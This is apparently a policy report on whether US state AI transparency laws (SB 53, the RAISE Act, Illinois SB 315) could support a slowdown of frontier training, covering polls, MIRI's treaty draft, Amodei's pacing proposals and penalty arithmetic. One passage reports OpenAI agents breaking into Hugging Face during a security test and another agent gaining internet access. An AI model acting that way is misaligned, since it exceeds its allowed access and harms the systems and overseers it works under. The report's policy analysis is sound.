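| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on building more powerful AI, or no regulation? | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same voters | The same ban, or mandatory guardrails? | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose the Sanders and Casar bill? | 68% | 25% |
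| Politico, September 2026 | Americans | Pause development of more advanced models, or continue? | 48% | 31% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that outperforms people at most tasks? | 67% | 16% |

The AI Policy Institute's pair of questions is the most useful, because the ban was the same in both. It would outlaw building systems more powerful than today's until further research had proved them safe. Support fell by 42 percentage points when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails. At least 42% of the sample therefore chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails. These voters resemble legislator B, who would accept a pause but prefers something milder.

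Support for banning a local data center also depended on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% would ban one if the alternative was a data center built under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with safeguards.

Voters prefer a ban to no regulation by more than three to one, but they reject a ban by about the same ratio when the alternative is milder safety regulation. Supporters and opponents of a ban can therefore both truthfully cite public opinion. Congress is more likely to face the choice between a ban and milder regulation if leaders bring up a safety bill alongside a pause. If they bring up only a pause, members would be deciding something closer to a ban versus no regulation.

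The Data for Progress result is hard to compare with the others, because someone who liked either the bill's pause or its permanent ban might have supported the whole bill. On superintelligence alone, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building it.

Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause and that it would last until stronger regulations were in place. Its question mentioned no drawbacks or alternatives. Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, and found less support for a pause. The polls were a year apart and used different samples, so the wording probably explains only part of the gap.

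Many people want AI development to slow down but not stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. People can hold both views and still want AI to slow down, but a pause by the United States alone would make it hard to satisfy both.

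Questions about speed produce steadier results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 64% in an October AP-NORC poll. Pew recorded 16% as not sure, whereas nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds, so the similar totals don't prove that opinion stayed the same over the summer. A person can also think AI is moving too fast and still prefer audits, taxes or a treaty to a pause.

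Republican voters look more open to restraint than their leaders in Congress. About half told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 56% of Republicans preferred the temporary ban to no regulation, though only 18% preferred it to guardrails. A Republican member who opposed every AI rule would disagree with many of these voters, but one who supported guardrails and opposed a pause would not.

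Members of Congress also care about how strongly people hold a view. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those worried about superintelligence.

### The opposite mistake

Lopsided votes for transparency also don't show that legislators would support measures that require sacrifice. The Illinois House passed its audit bill 110 to 0 with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. A member could take a popular position on AI safety without upsetting the leading companies or asking constituents to give anything up. Some members may have voted for transparency because they hoped it would reduce the demand for stronger rules.

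Support was often lower for bills that restricted more. In California's Assembly, 60% of members voted for SB 1047 and 74% for the milder SB 53, and Maine's House passed its data center pause only narrowly. But SB 1047 had slightly more support than SB 53 in the California Senate, so a bill's strictness does not fully explain its level of support.

Public support for restraint may also depend on how a poll words the question. In a September 2025 survey of 1,700 registered voters, 79% wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57% wanted more government oversight even if AI progress slowed, according to Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025). The mention of slower progress may not explain the difference. Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* (2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80% wanted the government to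 put safety first even if that slowed development. People may just like the word "safety" more than "government oversight".

"Slower progress" is also a vague description of what people would give up. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 chose careful development over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Almost any safety rule could count as careful development, and respondents could choose it without accepting that China would take the lead. A pause would require them to accept more. CBS News found that people expect AI to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs, and a pause might delay some of those. Pollsters have rarely asked whether people would accept such a delay, and the legislators who voted for transparency laws did not have to decide whether they would.

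## How far do transparency laws fall short of what a slowdown would need?

A well-prepared developer could plan, train and release a model using ten times the state laws' compute threshold without any delay from those laws. None of them lets anyone stop a training run, and their fines are tiny compared with what a large developer would lose by waiting. They do supply definitions, reporting channels and auditors that a slowdown could use. How far they fall short depends on the kind of slowdown, because its advocates want very different things.

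### What the proposals ask for

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that fears AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would locate existing chips, keep any group of more than sixteen H100 chips in monitored buildings, and give inspectors physical access. They would also restrict research on better algorithms. The halt could last decades, and might end once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

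In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for much less. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). They wanted society to have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

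Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
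- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". On 30 November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Parts of the outline would nonetheless restrain training. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists risk assessments before training and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build more advanced ones. The Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) adds that authorities could halt the training or use of highly capable models that fail safety standards. Amodei therefore opposes a general pause but would accept halting a particular training run.

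OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, to training, though it calls full safety cases an aspiration. Its guidelines do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

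### Eight requirements

A law that slowed training in any of these ways would need most of the following:

- Power to stop a run. Someone other than the developer has to be able to halt training, as inspectors could under the MIRI draft and regulators could under Amodei's outline.
- A trigger. This could be a number of operations, a failed test or a missing safety case. Without one, officials would have to improvise, and developers could not plan.
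- Notice before training. A run may last only a month or two, so an official who learns of it from the model's release has learned too late.
- Coverage of later training and of models made by more efficient methods. Otherwise a developer can stay under the limit in pre-training and add the dangerous capabilities afterwards, or get them from less compute.
- Verification. Amodei would rely on evaluators inside companies, and MIRI on inspectors beside the chips.
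- Penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating.
- Reach across states and countries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem between companies: all might prefer to slow down together, but each fears losing ground if it does so alone. Countries face the same problem. The MIRI draft estimates that a pause by the United States alone might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.
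- A rule for ending the restraint. MIRI would wait for progress in alignment. Amodei would use a fixed period that regulators could extend, according to the Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).

Only the MIRI draft addresses all eight. A modest slowdown could work with weaker versions of several of them, but it would still require the power to stop or delay something.

The table scores each enacted law and, for contrast, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A 2 means the text would do the job for a frontier training run, a 1 means it would do part of the job, and a 0 means it would do none of it.

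| Requirement | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a run | 0: fines only | 0: fines only | 0: fines only | 0: voluntary audits | 0: regulates auditors | 2: halts training above 10^25 |
| Trigger | 1: whatever the developer promises in its framework | 1: whatever the developer promises | 1: whatever the developer promises, from 2028 | 0: none | 0: none | 2: 10^25 operations |
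| Notice before training | 0: none | 1: identifies the company, not the run | 1: identifies the company, not the run | 0: none | 0: none | 2: plans due before development |
| Later training and efficient methods | 1: counts fine-tuning, misses models below 10^26 | 1: counts fine-tuning, misses models below 10^26 | 1: counts fine-tuning, misses models below 10^26 | 0: no duty on models | 0: no duty on models | 1: covers fine-tuning, but the pause misses models below 10^25 |
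| Verification | 1: protected whistleblowers | 0: developer's own reports | 1: yearly audit, protected whistleblowers | 1: standards for voluntary auditors | 1: independence rules for auditors | 1: department reviews models |
| Penalties that outweigh the gain | 0: up to $1 million | 0: up to $3 million | 0: up to $3 million | 0: verifier loses its designation | 0: auditor leaves the register | 2: prison, dissolution |
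| Reach | 1: shapes practice nationally, not abroad | 1: shapes practice nationally, not abroad | 1: shapes practice nationally, not abroad | 0: California scheme | 0: California scheme | 1: national; seeks agreements abroad |
| Rule for ending | 0: no restraint to end | 0: no restraint to end | 0: no restraint to end | 0: no restraint to end | 0: no restraint to end | 1: ends when a regulator is ready, whatever the risk |
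| Total out of 16 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Some of these scores are debatable. The New York and Illinois filings contain so little about training that a stricter scorer would give them no points for notice. A more generous scorer might give the frontier acts a point for power to stop, because an attorney general could try to get a court order under general business law. Either change would move a total by one point.

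The totals also make the laws look closer to a slowdown than they are, because strength on one requirement does not make up for weakness on another. Better audits, for example, cannot make up for having no power to act on the findings. The bill provides plenty of power but scores no better than Illinois's law on verification, and a ban that officials cannot verify mainly restrains developers who already intended to comply.

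### A 10^27 run in 2027

Suppose a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue plans a training run of 10^27 operations. It uses 500,000 of the chips from the earlier examples, which together draw about 700 megawatts. At 40% utilisation they perform 2 × 10^20 operations a second, so the run takes 58 days and, at $2 per chip-hour, costs about $1.4 billion. The developer starts on 1 March 2027, uses the finished model internally from the end of April, and releases it on 1 July.

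| Stage | State duties | Days of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, to 28 February | File disclosure statements and pay fees in New York and Illinois, if it develops or will offer the model there; have a safety framework in place under California and New York law | 0 if it files ahead, about 1 if it forgets |
| Training, 1 March to 28 April | Follow the framework (California, New York); report serious incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York, Illinois), or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 0 |
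| Internal use, 29 April to 30 June | Send each of the three states a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months; keep following the framework | 0 |
| Release, 1 July | Publish a report on the model by the day of release in all three states, with summaries of the risk assessments | 0 if staff write it during testing |

Illinois's framework and audit duties start too late to affect this run, and California's audit laws would not bind the developer. Even if Illinois's duties were already in force, they would not delay the run, because the audit is annual and no stage has to wait for it.

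A delay could occur if the developer had promised in its framework to pause under certain conditions and those conditions arose. The state would then be enforcing the company's own rule. A badly organised company could also be delayed if it had no framework or had not run the tests it promised, but a company able to assemble half a million chips could presumably meet those requirements on time.

This run would be illegal under the MIRI draft. The cluster would pass 10^24 operations after about 83 minutes. OpenAI's proposal would not restrict the pre-training, but it would require safety documents before each round of reinforcement learning continued. The delay would depend on how long the documents took to write and, more importantly, on whether anyone outside the company could reject them.

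Under Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, a model finished on 28 April could not help improve the capabilities of its successors until between 27 June and 27 July, though its release on 1 July could still go ahead. Its designers could keep working on the next model by hand or with older models, so the wait would slow them only to the extent that they needed the new one. The wait could take up a large part of the time between generations at a company where AI did most of the research, but would hardly matter where people still did most of it. That fits Amodei's purpose, which is to stop AI from building better AI faster than people can follow.

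Companies have already imposed longer delays on themselves than these state laws would. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). After another agent gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI paused again and resumed on 1 October, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's new safety requirements, which include safety cases, "slow the pace of model releases". Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and NTV reports that it will wait longer if its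 safety work is not finished by then. Anthropic has also begun a 14-day trial of Amodei's waiting period.

These delays show that developers can slow down for weeks and survive commercially. But each company decided when to end its delay. No state official could have made Anthropic wait until January if it had changed its mind in December.

### Thirteen minutes of income

The developer in the example takes in $40 billion a year, or about $76,000 a minute. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 13 minutes of revenue, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois can charge for a repeat violation equals about 39 minutes. An attorney general might persuade a court to treat each day of a 58-day run as a separate violation, which in California would come to $58 million, or roughly half a day's revenue.

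A company that delays a model keeps its other sales, so it is fairer to compare the fine with what the company would gain by breaking the rule than with its total revenue. Suppose the new model would add 10% to revenue, or about $11 million a day. By refusing to wait 60 days, the company would gain about $660 million before costs. If it expected a one-in-four chance of being caught and fined, the fine would have to exceed $2.6 billion to outweigh that gain on average. These figures are assumptions, but the resulting estimate would have to be more than two thousand times too high for a $1 million fine to be enough.

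Fines are only part of the deterrent. A business caught training a model that had failed the company's own safety tests might also lose customers, employees and the goodwill of regulators, which could hurt it more than any of these penalties. That risk would most deter companies that market themselves as careful, and least deter reckless companies with popular products, which are the ones a binding law would be meant to restrain.

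### How better algorithms erode a cap

A cap fixed at 10^25 operations gets weaker every year as algorithms improve. In Senate testimony, Amodei (2023) put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at roughly twofold a year. The MIRI draft uses a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, citing a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. That study's 95% range was wide, from a 1.8-fold to a 5.3-fold fall a year (a halving every 5 to 14 months).

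If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, a run under the cap catches up with one R times larger after log R ÷ log r years:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a 10^25 run matches a 10^26 run of today | Years until a 10^24 run matches a 10^27 run of today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 | 11.6 |
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.4 | 4.2 |

The threefold estimate predates the summer of 2026. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. If some of that speed comes from better algorithms, even the bottom row could be too slow. Progress is also uneven. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress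 at once.

However, a cap might slow the erosion, because researchers often have to test a new method at large scale before they trust it, and some methods help only in large models. But a cap would also give researchers a strong reason to look for methods that need less compute, so the net effect is hard to predict.

A legislature could lower the cap on a schedule. To hold capability steady at the threefold rate, a cap of 10^25 would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^24 after a year, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run. After three years it would be 3.7 × 10^23, and the law would restrict many more companies and some universities. The MIRI draft avoids repeatedly lowering the cap by restricting the research itself, which is much more intrusive and harder to police. A short pause needs either measure less, because at the threefold rate a run at the cap gains only about a factor of 1.7 in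 six months.

The same erosion affects the transparency laws more slowly, because the leading companies keep making their training runs larger and so stay above 10^26 operations. But a company that matched the abilities of a 10^26 model a year later with 3.3 × 10^25 operations would have no obligations under the three states' laws. If it had little revenue, it might escape the heavier duties regardless of its compute. Lawfare describes the $500 million revenue condition as a way to shield smaller labs from undue burdens, though it adds that start-ups dispute how much the condition protects them. The exemption is reasonable for a law about paperwork, but a law meant to slow training would need a different test, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its owner's revenue.

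### Groundwork or substitute?

Supporters of transparency laws, including people who disagree about whether to pause at all, often defend them as a first step. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June he thought the existing laws were not enough, and wanted the release of unsafe models "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The MIRI draft would also start with transparency measures and build towards a halt in stages, as arms control agreements have done.

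There are practical reasons for this order. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote in a critique that OpenAI's proposed federal framework "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". An official cannot judge that a model has failed a safety test until there is an agreed test and people trained to run it. Illinois's audits will create paid work for such people from 2028, and California's register will set rules for them. The laws' definitions have already spread to the FRONTIER Act, whose power to suspend development relies on very similar ones.

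The reporting channels are less impressive. The European Union also requires developers to report incidents, but Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The institute suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may partly explain this. The American acts mostly require reports only after death, injury or catastrophic damage, so an official relying on them could easily miss the early signs that would justify stopping a training run.

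Critics see the laws as a way for companies to look regulated. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping its older safety policy, which he says shows that it will make one submission for the law and another "for real". He also doubts that mandatory tests and audits would effectively constrain companies.

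OpenAI has a similar arrangement. In May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's and Europe's rules (OpenAI, 2026). The company's Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The risk assessments in the Frontier Governance Framework cover models released to outsiders, but they cover OpenAI's internal use only in some cases.

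Each state enforces the framework a company publishes under that state's act. If a company puts a promise to stop training only in its other policy, the strongest constraint in the state acts may not apply to that promise. An attorney general could still argue that a false public promise was a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Companies in every industry write separate documents for regulators, and a narrow one doesn't necessarily mean the wider policy is insincere.

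New York provides the best evidence that a transparency law can displace something stronger, because Governor Hochul proposed a near copy of California's SB 53 in place of the legislature's ban on releases. SB 53 gave her a respectable alternative that another governor had already signed and that companies were preparing to follow. Without it she might have accepted more of the ban, or she might have vetoed the whole bill, as Newsom did with SB 1047, and left New York with nothing. Polls are consistent with the critics' argument, since far fewer voters choose a ban when the alternative is guardrails than when it is no regulation.

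But the laws have not quieted demands for restraint overall. The employees' letter, Amodei's outline and the Sanders and Casar bill all came after California and New York had passed their laws. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying "Laws are better" than blog posts, and again called for a ban. The Hugging Face incident probably explains much of this, so the timing doesn't prove that transparency laws encourage further steps. It does count against the stronger form of the critics' claim, that passing a transparency law uses up the public's interest in the subject.

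On balance, the national record better fits the view that transparency laws are groundwork for a slowdown, while New York better fits the view that they are a substitute for one. Which view proves right elsewhere depends on whether legislators return to these laws, because groundwork has the same effect as a substitute if nobody builds on it.

### The smallest amendments that would make a brake

Despite their low scores, New York's and Illinois's laws are closer than California's to allowing a halt, because both already make a disclosure statement a condition of development. If New York inserted the word "approved" before "disclosure statement" and let the regulator refuse approval on safety grounds, the filing requirement would become a licensing requirement that the state could use to halt development. The legislature would also have to require a separate statement for each training run,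 because otherwise a company could get approval once and train whatever it liked.

A notice requirement alone would not delay a training run. If the developer in the example had to give 60 days' notice, it would file at the end of December and start on 1 March as planned. The notice would give officials time to act, but only a power to refuse would delay the run.

California would need more words. SB 53 could become a conditional brake with three changes:

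- Developers must state in their frameworks the test results that would make them stop training. The act now leaves that subject out of its list of ten.
- A weaker version of a promise takes effect only some months after publication, so that a company cannot drop the promise and start the run on the same day.
- The Attorney General may ask a court to stop a run that breaches the framework.

The last of these, the power to order a company to stop, matters most because it does not depend on the size of the fine. It also has precedents in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as first passed, though only against releases and forbidden uses. A company could still choose lax conditions, so a stricter version would let a state agency set minimum conditions.

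Auditors in Illinois will already report whether a developer followed its own framework. The legislature could also forbid a developer to start a new training run above 10^26 operations until it had corrected any serious breach in the latest report. This would restrain only companies that had broken their own rules, and it would let an audit delay training, which a $1 million fine does not do. California could do the same only if SB 813 lost its clause on audits, and AB 1405 would then supply the register of auditors.

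Even with all of these changes, the law's reach would be limited. A developer could avoid a New York rule on development in the state by training in Texas. New York could respond by barring anyone from offering a model in the state if it was trained without the approval, so developers would risk losing the New York market wherever they trained. But the state could not reach a foreign developer that did no business there. The FRONTIER Act, if passed in its July form, might also override the approval requirement entirely.
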